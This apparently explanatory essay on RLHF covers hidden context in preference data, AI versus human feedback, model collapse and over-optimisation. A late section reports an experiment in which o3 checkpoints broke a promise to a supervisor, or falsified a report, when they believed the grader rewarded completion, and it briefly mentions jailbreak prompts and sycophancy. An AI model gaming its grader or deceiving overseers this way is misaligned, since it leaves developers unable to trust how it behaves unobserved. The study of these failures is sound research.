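A third approach changes what the reward model learns. In a lecture on preference data, Lambert describes preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number". Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out the effects of this squashing in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's income, biases or instructions.

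Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to university. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose reading about it is worth −1 point to 80% of users and +20 points to the other 20%, for an average benefit of 3.2 points. Because 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves the grant out, the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 scores the answer that mentions it lower by ln 4, or about 1.39.

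If the poorer students gained only two points each, the average benefit would be −0.4, but no comparison would change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons do give the right ranking in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

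They also prove that, with hidden context, a reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's count is its average chance of beating the other answers, if raters compare all pairs equally often. Suppose 60% of raters rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to B.

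Without C in the comparisons, A would have won, so the developer's choice of which answers to show can change the result. Raters could also manipulate the result. If A's supporters pretended to like B least, A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version outputs an average and a spread, and another outputs a probability for each of several scores. They tested both on Anthropic data in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The data given to the reward model didn't show which standard applied to which comparison. With the average-and-spread version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop was a sign that the data lacked information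 that had affected the raters' judgements.

They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The model that predicts a range of possible scores did so for 32% when the researchers used its average score, but for only 13% when they used a score near the bottom of the range. Its accuracy on harmless requests was 66% with either score, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues more generally for lowering the reward wherever it is uncertain.

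This caution would not help the poorer students, however, because a very low score for the grant answer would be −1, its value to the well-off majority. Raters can disagree about an answer because it is dangerous to a few people or because it is vital to a few, and cautious scoring penalizes both kinds of answer.

The predicted spread can also be hard to interpret. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They show that two rough labels per answer are enough to fix the scale, one for whether it passes a low standard and one for whether it passes a high standard. For example, if the standards are at 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 50% chance of passing the high one, its average must be 1 and its spread 1. Adding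 these labels improved results on four datasets, but the labels came from other reward models and model judges, so they may carry those models' biases.

An average and a spread also can't represent raters who split into two opposed groups. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, studied a dataset where several people scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The scores differed by at least two points for 43% of answers, and 24% received both low and high scores. The researchers built a reward model that starts from random noise and refines it into a score, as many image generators do with pictures. Running it 32 times on the same answer gives 32 scores, which may form separate clusters.

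These clusters partly matched the real disagreements. They appeared for 63% of the answers that people had given both low and high scores, but also for 38% of the answers whose human scores differed by at most one point. The extra information was still useful. When the researchers set aside the 30% of helpfulness comparisons in which the two answers' scores were hardest to tell apart, accuracy on the rest rose from 81% to 88%.

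Of the answers, 24% received both low and high scores for correctness, almost as many as for helpfulness. Many of these disagreements were presumably about facts, and one side was wrong. A reward model that represents both sides can't separate these disagreements from ones where people care about different things.

### Who decides what is a mistake?

The Linda problem has a logically correct answer, but other supposed biases are harder to call mistakes. Someone who refuses a coin toss that would win them $150 or lose them $100 gives up an average gain of $25. A model judge might attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. But the person may care more about security than about extra money.

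Loyalty to family is a similar case. A rater may prefer an answer that advises lending money to a struggling brother over one that advises giving it to a stranger in greater need. Irving and Askell list favouring one's own group as an ethical bias, but many people would consider helping a brother a duty. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that we can't tell which description is right from the rater's behaviour alone.

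Horter and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be called paternalistic, since it lets a language model discount what a person explicitly said. They answer that they intervene only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a model should not learn the shortcuts that help people think quickly without those shortcuts being examined, since its users may accept its answers with little question.

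This is a good answer for errors of logic or probability, and giving a judgement less weight is milder than reversing it. It is less convincing where experiments show only that people are inconsistent. The preference reversals in the betting experiments, for example, don't show which answer was the mistake. Another concern is that a model judge, not a psychologist, decides whether a particular choice shows the bias, and the rater has no chance to reply.

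Developers could give raters a chance to reconsider judgements that may be biased. In a 2018 talk, Askell imagined someone who learns that their decision was biased, agrees that they don't want to be biased in that way, and changes their answer. On this test, a choice is a mistake if the person would withdraw it after hearing why it might be wrong. Most of the students who contradicted themselves when betting real money had made a mistake in this sense, but two had not. The test takes time, though, and a persuasive explanation might talk people out of something they value. Askell also warned that a system could learn to convince people by appealing to their worst instincts.

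Sometimes people can agree that a judgement is biased without agreeing on the right answer. Irving and Askell mention an experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical CVs depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. People can see that the name should not matter without knowing whom the employer should hire. But this check depends on people agreeing about which details are irrelevant, and they don't agree about whether it matters that the person in need is one's brother.

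Whether a developer may overrule a rater also depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's judgement, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority of their own. A developer can reasonably correct a rater of the first kind who misread its rules, or discount evidence from a rater who was probably misled. If raters have authority because they represent the public, discounting their answers is more like discounting votes, and evidence of bias would not be enough to justify it.

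Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to survive any amount of reflection. In those cases, they would have an AI system choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the question to further human deliberation. An assistant could follow this advice by explaining the case for both the brother and the stranger. But if a developer gives the loyal rater's choice a lower β, the reward model will tend to favour the stranger before any user asks the question.

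## Can AI judgements replace human ones in training?

Horter and colleagues used a model judge to decide how much each rater's choice should count. A developer can go further and let the model make the choice, then train on its judgements instead of human ones. These judgements are called AI feedback. Developers disagreed at first about whether AI feedback worked well, but it eventually became the default, according to Lambert in *Lecture 7* of the course on RLHF.

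### From written principles to a reward model

The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 for its Claude models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of AI-generated data for RLHF. The method starts with a constitution, a list of principles that people write, such as "Is the answer truthful?" or "Is the answer encouraging violence?"

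In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers. Suppose a user asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour, and the model suggests slashing the neighbour's tyres in its first draft. The training program draws a principle from the list, perhaps the one about violence, and prompts the model to use it to criticise the draft and then rewrite it. After several rounds with different principles, the developer fine-tunes the model on the request and the final version.

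The second stage replaces the human raters with a feedback model. The developer gives it a request, two answers marked A and B, and one or more of the principles, and it picks the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. With early feedback models, the developer ended the prompt with "The answer is:" and checked whether A or B had the higher probability of coming next. Newer ones usually explain their reasoning before they choose. The developer then fits a reward model to these choices and continues with reinforcement learning as usual.

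Since late 2024, developers have also used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single request. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and softer principles, such as using engaging language. A model judge checks each answer against the list. Another model usually writes the rubric, but people write that model's instructions, which may set how many criteria to include and how much each can count.

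### Why developers switched

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human comparison costs $1 to more than $10 and an AI comparison costs less than one cent. At these prices, the roughly 100,000 comparisons needed to close most of the gap between Llama and Gemma would cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from a model.

AI feedback is also faster. A small contract for human preference data might cost $500,000 and run for six weeks, and developers expect to throw away much of the early work. The delay matters because comparisons are most useful when they compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one. By the time human judgements arrive, the developer may have moved on to a newer version.

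AI judgements are useful for training only if they are reliable. Lambert recalls that models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to supervise training, and that model judges became usable with GPT-4. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of human and AI examples. Some early studies of this kind concluded that AI feedback could completely replace human raters, but they mostly tested ordinary chat.

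How far models have replaced people depends on the type of data. Models now write most demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. People still create the benchmarks and their correct answers. Preference data falls in between. NVIDIA, for example, has combined human comparisons bought from Scale AI with feedback from language models. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although outsiders don't know how much of it their latest models use. Lambert suggests that some of this advantage may come from the requests people write and the feedback users leave, rather than from raters' verdicts.

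### What the same money buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and AI data at equal cost. They trained three small base models, from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families, to answer requests helpfully or to summarise Reddit posts. They estimated that human comparisons cost $1.30 each. For the AI data, one model wrote the conversations and pairs of answers, and a larger one chose the better answer by a majority of 32 votes. Each AI comparison cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries, nearly all of it for the votes. With $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI comparisons for helpfulness.

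After training, another model judged each model's answers against reference answers that people had preferred. Most of the benefit from the AI data came from the first few hundred dollars' worth, and adding more could do harm. At the $1,000 level, the Olmo model's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

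Human data did little for helpfulness at $1,000 but kept improving the models as the budget grew. At $13,000, the best human dataset overtook the best AI result for the Llama and Qwen models, though not for Olmo. Human data never caught up on summaries, where Llama's win rate reached 59% with human data and 72% with AI data. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and took about 6,000 to recover.

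With 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget spent on human judgements and the rest on AI ones, the Llama model's win rate on summaries was only 52% to 56%, lower than with either source alone.

These results are useful to a developer with a limited budget, but they don't show that models judge better than people. The human and AI data differed in their requests and answers as well as their verdicts. Each model also began training by imitating the preferred answers. The human comparisons of summaries came from a 2020 dataset, and the AI data came from a much newer model, so the AI data may have helped mainly because its summaries were better written.

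The source of the human data also made a large difference. One dataset inferred preferences from Reddit scores, treating the comment with more votes as the better answer. Training on it for helpfulness made all three models worse, whereas data from raters with explicit guidelines steadily improved them. People on Reddit also vote for jokes, and more of them see the early comments. A developer who replaces this kind of human data with AI feedback might get better results even if the AI is no better a judge than a careful rater.

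### Where human and AI verdicts diverge

To check the model judge that scored their results, Banerjee and colleagues had two of the researchers judge 50 of the same comparisons for each task. They also compared its judgements with those of a second model judge on a much larger set of comparisons.

| Who was compared | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
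| Model judge and first person | 72% | 78% |
| Model judge and second person | 76% | 66% |
| The two model judges | 84% | 66% |

With only 50 comparisons, most of the differences involving people could be due to chance. But the 60% for summaries is low, given that two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If people disagree this much about what makes a good summary, a model that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong, though replacing the rater still changes whose opinion the reward model learns.

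The 84% agreement between the two model judges also looks better than it is, because two judges will often agree by chance when most verdicts go the same way. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model judges scored 0.44 on helpfulness and the two people scored 0.58.

Nobody has fully worked out which questions AI feedback handles better or worse than human feedback. People seem to add most on hard comparisons. Lambert describes later research, covering reasoning as well as chat, that got the best results by sending difficult cases to people and most of the rest to a model. One such system, by Miranda and colleagues, predicts how well a reward model would perform with different divisions of the work between people and a model, then picks a promising one. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that this system was tested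 on reward models and on picking the best of several answers, but not on reinforcement learning.

This may explain why mixing failed for Banerjee and colleagues, who divided the money between the two sources without working out which comparisons most needed a person. But selecting comparisons also affects whose preferences the data represents. If a model judge is confident about a question on which a minority of users would disagree with it, a system that sends only uncertain cases to people will never collect those users' judgements on it.

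Model judges are also likely to disagree with people on matters of taste. Research on creative writing has found that the models agree poorly with professional writers. They can also judge unusual cases badly, as GPT-4o-mini did with the reworded moral scenarios.

### The habits of model judges

Developers have a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. The rule understates human bias, since raters share biases such as a liking for typical text. Its claim about AI data is more useful, because human raters' differing quirks partly cancel out, while a single model judge has the same quirks in every comparison.

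Researchers have found several such habits. Model judges may favour the answer in first or second position, regardless of its content. They tend to prefer longer answers, and their own answers to those of other models. Wu's experiments showed that some also change their judgements easily when contradicted. Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that judges prefer their own writing because they prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Other studies found that judges favour answers from related models and prefer typical AI style to less predictable human writing.

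Showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results cancels an AI judge's preference for one position. Asking the same judge many times only removes random variation, and it can make a consistent bias worse. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If it votes 32 times on each pair, the longer answer will win the majority about 90% of the time, excluding ties. In the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a reward model trained on single votes would score the longer answer 0.41 higher, while one trained on the majorities would score it 2.20 higher.

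Training makes models' writing more predictable. If it also strengthened their preference for predictable writing, AI feedback would reward that narrowing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether it does, using seven versions of two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, saved at successive stages of training. Each version wrote short stories and then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

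The writing became more predictable after training. As measured by a base model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. But the judges' preferences hardly changed. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point, though the uncertainty allows for growth of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most.

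A shift of five percentage points could still matter after reinforcement learning. If a judge with no preference started picking the predictable story 55% of the time, a reward model with β = 1 would score that story 0.20 higher. With λ = 0.1, ideal training would then multiply the odds of the model writing it by about 7.4. The study makes a large change in taste unlikely, at least for these two families, but doesn't rule out a small one that training could amplify. The untrained OLMo-2 model leaned slightly towards predictable stories, so a judge may have some of this taste before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

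It is also hard to tell when this taste is a bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Raising the randomness of the writing made it less predictable, but also produced a story in which a river had vanished centuries ago yet appeared on the map. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge that made the same choices might simply be picking the stories that made sense.

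Training had a much clearer effect on how the judges applied the word "creative". As a basic check, the researchers asked each judge to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Asked which was more creative, the two base models chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time. Every trained version chose it less than 50% of the time, and one Zephyr version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Asked which was better, every version, trained or not, chose the real story at least 88% of the time. Perhaps the Zephyr judge equated "creative" with "unusual".

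Some familiar biases also grew stronger with training. On questions about creativity, swapping the order of two stories shifted the base OLMo-2 judge's probabilities by 15 percentage points on average and the final version's by 37. Trained judges in both families also favoured longer stories more strongly on these questions. But when asked which story was better, OLMo-2's judges came to favour shorter ones. A length correction that works for one question might therefore make judgements on another worse. These were small models judging very short fiction, and stronger judges may do better, but a developer can easily run the scrambled-story check on any judge.

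### Removing the raters doesn't remove people

A model trained on AI feedback still depends on human judgement. People wrote most of the text that the AI judge learned language from, and people choose the principles, the judge and how to evaluate the result. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, no human rater labelled the AI data, but the researchers picked the judge and modelled the conversations on a human dataset from Anthropic. They also used answers that people had preferred as the standard for success, and labelled 100 comparisons themselves to check the judge that did the scoring.

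Human raters, like AI judges, work from written principles. Developers give them instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of details and corner cases. Replacing the rater with a model mainly changes who interprets those instructions. When they don't cover a case, a rater can draw on personal experience and values, while a model judge relies on what it learned in training. As the comparison of Llama and Gemma showed, that may depend on which base model the developer happened to choose.

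The companies' own documents show how much people still decide. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

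Even so, the models do not choose these values or decide who has authority over them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets firm boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct the models within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits that OpenAI and developers set. A model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision.

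OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, an essay from March 2026, gives a reason for this arrangement. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a fair reason for leaving many decisions to users. But OpenAI still makes moral decisions when it sets the boundaries and the default behaviour, and it doesn't settle them by a vote among raters or users.

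One such decision was to retire most of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that this removed sections telling models to love humanity and to be curious, which he regards as much more than matters of style. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Claude's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. The two companies have thus given different answers to an old question in moral philosophy. Anthropic still uses a constitution, although Lambert notes that its training methods have changed substantially since 2022.

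### Do written principles escape raters' biases?

Written principles can avoid some of the problems with raters, such as fatigue, and can forbid a bias that raters would reward. The Model Spec, for example, tells models to approach questions objectively by default and not to take a side just because the user seems to want to hear it. Thumbs-up ratings may push a model the other way. Principles are also easier to criticise. Mowshowitz could compare two versions of the Spec and object to what had been removed, whereas nobody could read 100,000 verdicts and find where the raters stopped favouring curiosity.

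But raters' biases can return through the judge, which may itself have learned from human preferences. A principle can't prevent this if the judge misreads it. For example, "choose the more creative story" is a sensible principle, but the Zephyr judge would have applied it very badly, at least to the scrambled stories.

Principles also carry their authors' biases, including unintended ones. In Constitutional AI, the program draws principles at random, so the result depends on which principles are on the list. Suppose a comforting answer competes with a blunt but more accurate one, and the judge sees one principle at a time. If three of the four principles concern kindness and one concerns truth, the comforting answer wins 75% of the comparisons, and a reward model with β = 1 scores it 1.10 higher. Adding a second principle about truth lowers the comforting answer's win rate to 60% and the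 gap in scores to 0.41. An author who writes three versions of the same idea for clarity may triple its weight without meaning to.

An error in a constitution is harder to dilute than a rater's error. If one of forty raters has an odd view of kindness, the other thirty-nine limit the damage, but an odd sentence in a constitution can affect every comparison that uses it. Asking more people to help write the principles could reduce the risk, though they would still have to agree on the wording.

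People agree most easily on vague principles, but these leave the hard cases to the judge. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when its values conflict. In the earlier example of whether to lend money to a struggling brother or to a stranger in greater need, nearly everyone would accept the principle "be fair", but it doesn't settle the question. "Treat everyone's needs equally" favours the stranger and "honour family obligations" favours the brother, so an author who chose either principle would be deciding for every user.

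## What happens when models keep learning from their own judgements?

A developer who trains a model on AI feedback can make that model the judge for the next one, and repeat the process. An error in the first judge's verdicts might fade, level off or grow over successive models. Errors can also build up when a developer keeps training one model towards a score that never changes, or when people absorb a model's opinions and pass them back to developers as new data.

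### When each model learns from the last

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied what happens to a language when each generation learns it from the one before, a process called iterated learning. Their mathematics applies to anything that learners pass on, including values. Each learner is Bayesian, which means it starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates those probabilities from the data. All the learners have the same prior.

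Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner in a chain picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probabilities, the chance that a later learner holds a given hypothesis approaches the hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner saw.

Suppose a model considers two hypotheses about how often people choose frank advice over gentle advice. Under H1, they choose the frank answer 80% of the time, and under H2 only 20%. H2 is correct, but every model starts with a prior of 0.7 on H1. The first model sees one human choice and picks a hypothesis. It then makes one choice of its own, which is all the second model sees.

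Seeing a frank choice raises the probability of H1 to 0.56/0.62, or 0.903. Seeing a gentle choice lowers it to 0.14/0.38, or 0.368. People choose the frank answer 20% of the time, so the chance that the first model holds H1 is

0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.475

A model that holds H1 makes the frank choice 80% of the time, so by the same arithmetic the next model learns H1 from it with probability 0.796. The chance that the second model holds H1 is therefore 0.475 × 0.796 + 0.525 × 0.475, or 0.63. For the third model it is 0.68, and each further round closes about two thirds of the remaining gap to 0.7. In the long run, models make the frank choice 62% of the time, compared with 20% for people, even though people's views have not changed.

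The chain settles at 0.7 because that is the only value the learning process leaves unchanged. If 70% of models hold H1, 62% of their choices are frank, and the next models hold H1 with probability 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368, which is 0.7 again.

Giving each model more data slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. With ten choices each instead of one, the chance of holding H1 is 4% after one round and 30% after ten, but it still tends to 70%. The exception is when the two hypotheses can't produce the same choices. For example, if people who fit H1 always chose frankness and people who fit H2 never did, every model would learn the correct hypothesis and pass it on.

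The result also depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. If each model adopts the more likely one, the example settles at 50% for any prior on H1 between 0.5 and 0.8. With a prior above 0.8, every model adopts H1 regardless of the data it sees. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as choosing the most likely hypothesis, so the simple version of their theorem may not describe real models well. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) also notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

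Experimental evidence from people supports the theorem. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), participants learned how one quantity depended on another from the previous participant's answers. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that the chains of participants settled within four generations on a straight line in which both quantities rise together, whatever the first participants had seen.

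A language model's initial leanings are the closest thing it has to a prior. A long chain of judges built on Llama might therefore drift towards "freedom", and one built on Gemma towards "love", even if both started from the same human comparisons.

### How much fresh human data is enough?

Adding human choices to the chain changes where it settles. If a person supplies the single choice in half of the rounds, the chance of holding H1 settles at 0.57 instead of 0.7. Even if a person supplies it every time, the chance is still 0.475, because one choice is weak evidence against a strong prior. But if each model sees ten fresh human choices along with one from the previous model, the chance settles at about 0.03. The result depends on whether each round brings enough human evidence to outweigh the prior. Fresh choices would also show whether people had started to want franker advice, which a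 closed chain cannot detect.

Changing the training schedule can help without new human data, but only up to a point. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) looks for ways to stop the prior from taking over. It finds that a chain can stay mostly within its starting set of hypotheses, but isn't guaranteed to keep their original weights. A chain of models might therefore preserve both sides of a moral disagreement but not the share of people on each side.

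### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, which happens when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. Rare content disappears first, and the output becomes narrower until it degenerates. Part of the cause is chance. If 1% of people hold some view, a random sample of 100 judgements misses it 37% of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample gets no evidence that the view exists.

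Guo and colleagues tracked 50 types of sentence construction in two language models with 7 billion parameters as the models learned from their own writing. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared after about four generations on average, whereas basic sentence patterns lasted about nine. The models also replaced irregular verb forms with regular ones, such as "wrung" with "wringed".

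Keeping only 70% of the passages in each generation preserved the systematic link between sentence structure and meaning when a larger model chose the passages, but not when they were chosen at random. The larger model checked whether each passage was consistent and whether a reader could extract information from it. The study's measure of the link was 0.41 at the start. After ten generations, it was 0.48 with the quality check, 0.33 with random selection and 0.31 with no selection.

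So a loop can remain fairly stable without new human text if something outside it checks the output. But even with the quality check, the share of regular English verb forms rose from 62% to 71%. The check also measured clarity, and the passages could all be clear even if a minority's values had disappeared from them.

This experiment discarded its human data after one round, but most developers would keep theirs. A simplified calculation shows the effect of keeping the human data. Suppose each model in a series estimates, on a numerical scale, how frank people want advice to be. The first model learns only from people. Each model's judgements contain some random error and lean one point further towards frankness than the data it learned from.

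| Training data for each new model | Random error after ten models (variance, first model = 1) | Lean after ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's judgements | 10 | 10 points |
| All judgements so far, human and AI | 1.5 | 2.9 points |
| Half new human judgements, half from the previous model | 1.3 | 2 points |

Keeping all the old data almost stops the random error from growing, and that error never exceeds 1.65 no matter how many models follow. The bias keeps growing, though very slowly, and reaches about 5 points after a hundred models. Only a steady supply of new human judgements puts a limit on the bias.

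Results from real models are more mixed. Guo and colleagues cite work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which accumulating data protected against collapse, but they also cite Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who found strong collapse even when only a small fraction of the data was synthetic. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because researchers define model collapse in different ways. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions.

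### Training too hard against a fixed score

A developer can create a similar problem, called over-optimisation, with a single language model and a single reward model. This happens when the developer trains the language model so hard towards a learned score that the true quality of its answers stops improving or gets worse. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those the raters saw, and training moves the language model's answers away from them.

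Suppose the quality of an answer peaks at 300 words and then declines, but the raters saw almost no answers that long. The answers they saw averaged 150 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and within that range longer answers were usually better. A reward model that fits a straight line to their judgements adds three points for every extra 100 words. If answer lengths follow a bell curve, ideal training lengthens the average answer by 75/λ words, where λ is the drift penalty.

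| Drift penalty λ | Average length | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 words | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 225 words | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 300 words | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | 450 words | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 525 words | 12.8 | −1.3 |

At first, true quality and the reward model's score both rise. Then true quality falls while the score keeps rising, and at λ = 0.25 all the benefit of training is gone. A developer who could see only the score would have no reason to stop, as in Wu's experiment with switched labels.

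The formula and numbers are invented, but they show what keeps this loop stable. A high enough drift penalty keeps the answers close to those the raters judged. Alternatively, the developer can ask raters to judge the new, longer answers and refit the reward model, which would then learn that 500 words is too many.

Even without a mistaken rule like this one, random error in the score can do damage. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that tests several possible changes to itself and keeps the best one if it seems to be an improvement. The paper proves that when every proposed change is slightly harmful, the system steadily gets worse, even though every change it accepts looks like an improvement.

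For example, suppose each change lowers accuracy by half a point, and the test measures each change with an independent error of about one point. The best of eight changes will look like an improvement 95% of the time. After ten rounds, the system will have lost nearly five points, even though every change it accepted appeared to help. With 25 times as many test questions, the error falls to 0.2 points, and the system accepts a harmful change in only 5% of rounds.

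This result assumes new test questions in each round. Reusing the same questions, which is more common, may make the system less likely to replace its current version. A version that got lucky on those questions has an inflated score, so later versions have trouble beating it. The system would then decline less but might keep a mediocre version for a long time.

### Models that learn to please the grader

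In the example of answer length, the trained model becomes more likely to write long answers without needing to know anything about the reward model. A capable model might instead learn that something is grading it, work out what the grader rewards, and aim for that.

A model that follows the grader is hard to tell from one that follows the developer, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) told them apart by changing what models believed about the grader. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

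The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete the task.

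| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more honest than the early one when it had learned that honesty would score well, and much less honest when it had learned the opposite. Its good behaviour would have reassured anyone who tested it only under the conditions in the second column. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

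Højmark and colleagues also used choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and European law. Training changed the results much less when the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

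The increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others, including one set of ordinary programming exercises. An unnoticed difference between the invented documents could also have favoured the grader. The experiment shows that more training against a score can make a model's honesty depend more on what it has learned about the score, but because these versions had no safety training, it doesn't show how the released o3 would behave.

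For a developer hoping to learn human values, a model that optimizes for its grader's approval is a worse problem than one that gives overlong answers. New comparisons would correct the reward model's mistake about length. But a model optimizing for approval would adapt to the new comparisons too, and the developer would learn little about what it does when no one is grading.

### People who learn from a biased model

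As models change, human judgements can change too, because people learn from the systems they use. Their later judgements may then become training data.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a small bias from people to a model and back to people. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers chose "sad" for 65% of new groups.

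The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the faces are a poor guide to people's answers, a network can still improve its accuracy by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training networks on artificial labels. In one test, the labels were accurate except for a few switched to make 53% of them "sad", and the network's bias matched the labels' bias of three points. When the labels were assigned at random, with 53% "sad", the network classified every group as sad.

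New participants then did the task with the biased network. They gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before this stage, they had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, 61% of their first answers were "sad". They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same group of faces, so they had learned the bias and were applying it to new faces.

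Bias did not grow in a chain made up only of people. Participants who studied other people's answers chose "sad" 55% of the time, not significantly different from the original 53%, and another group who interacted with them did not become more biased. When the researchers told participants that the biased network was a person, their bias grew, but by less. Glickman and Sharot suggest two causes: a model's answers are more consistent than a person's and so easier to learn from, and people may assume a model is better at the task.

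Because this experiment tested real people, it is stronger evidence about human behaviour than a simulation. However, nobody completed the loop by training a second network on the new participants' answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. Participants also had little reason to hold firm opinions on the task, and they were shown the network's answer hundreds of times. The loop can also be beneficial, since people who worked with an accurate system made better judgements.

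Flattery could strengthen the loop in chatbots. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, but made them trust and prefer the model more. If a developer trains on those people's ratings, the model will become more sycophantic, and its users may come to want even more flattery.

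### Preferences that an AI system can change

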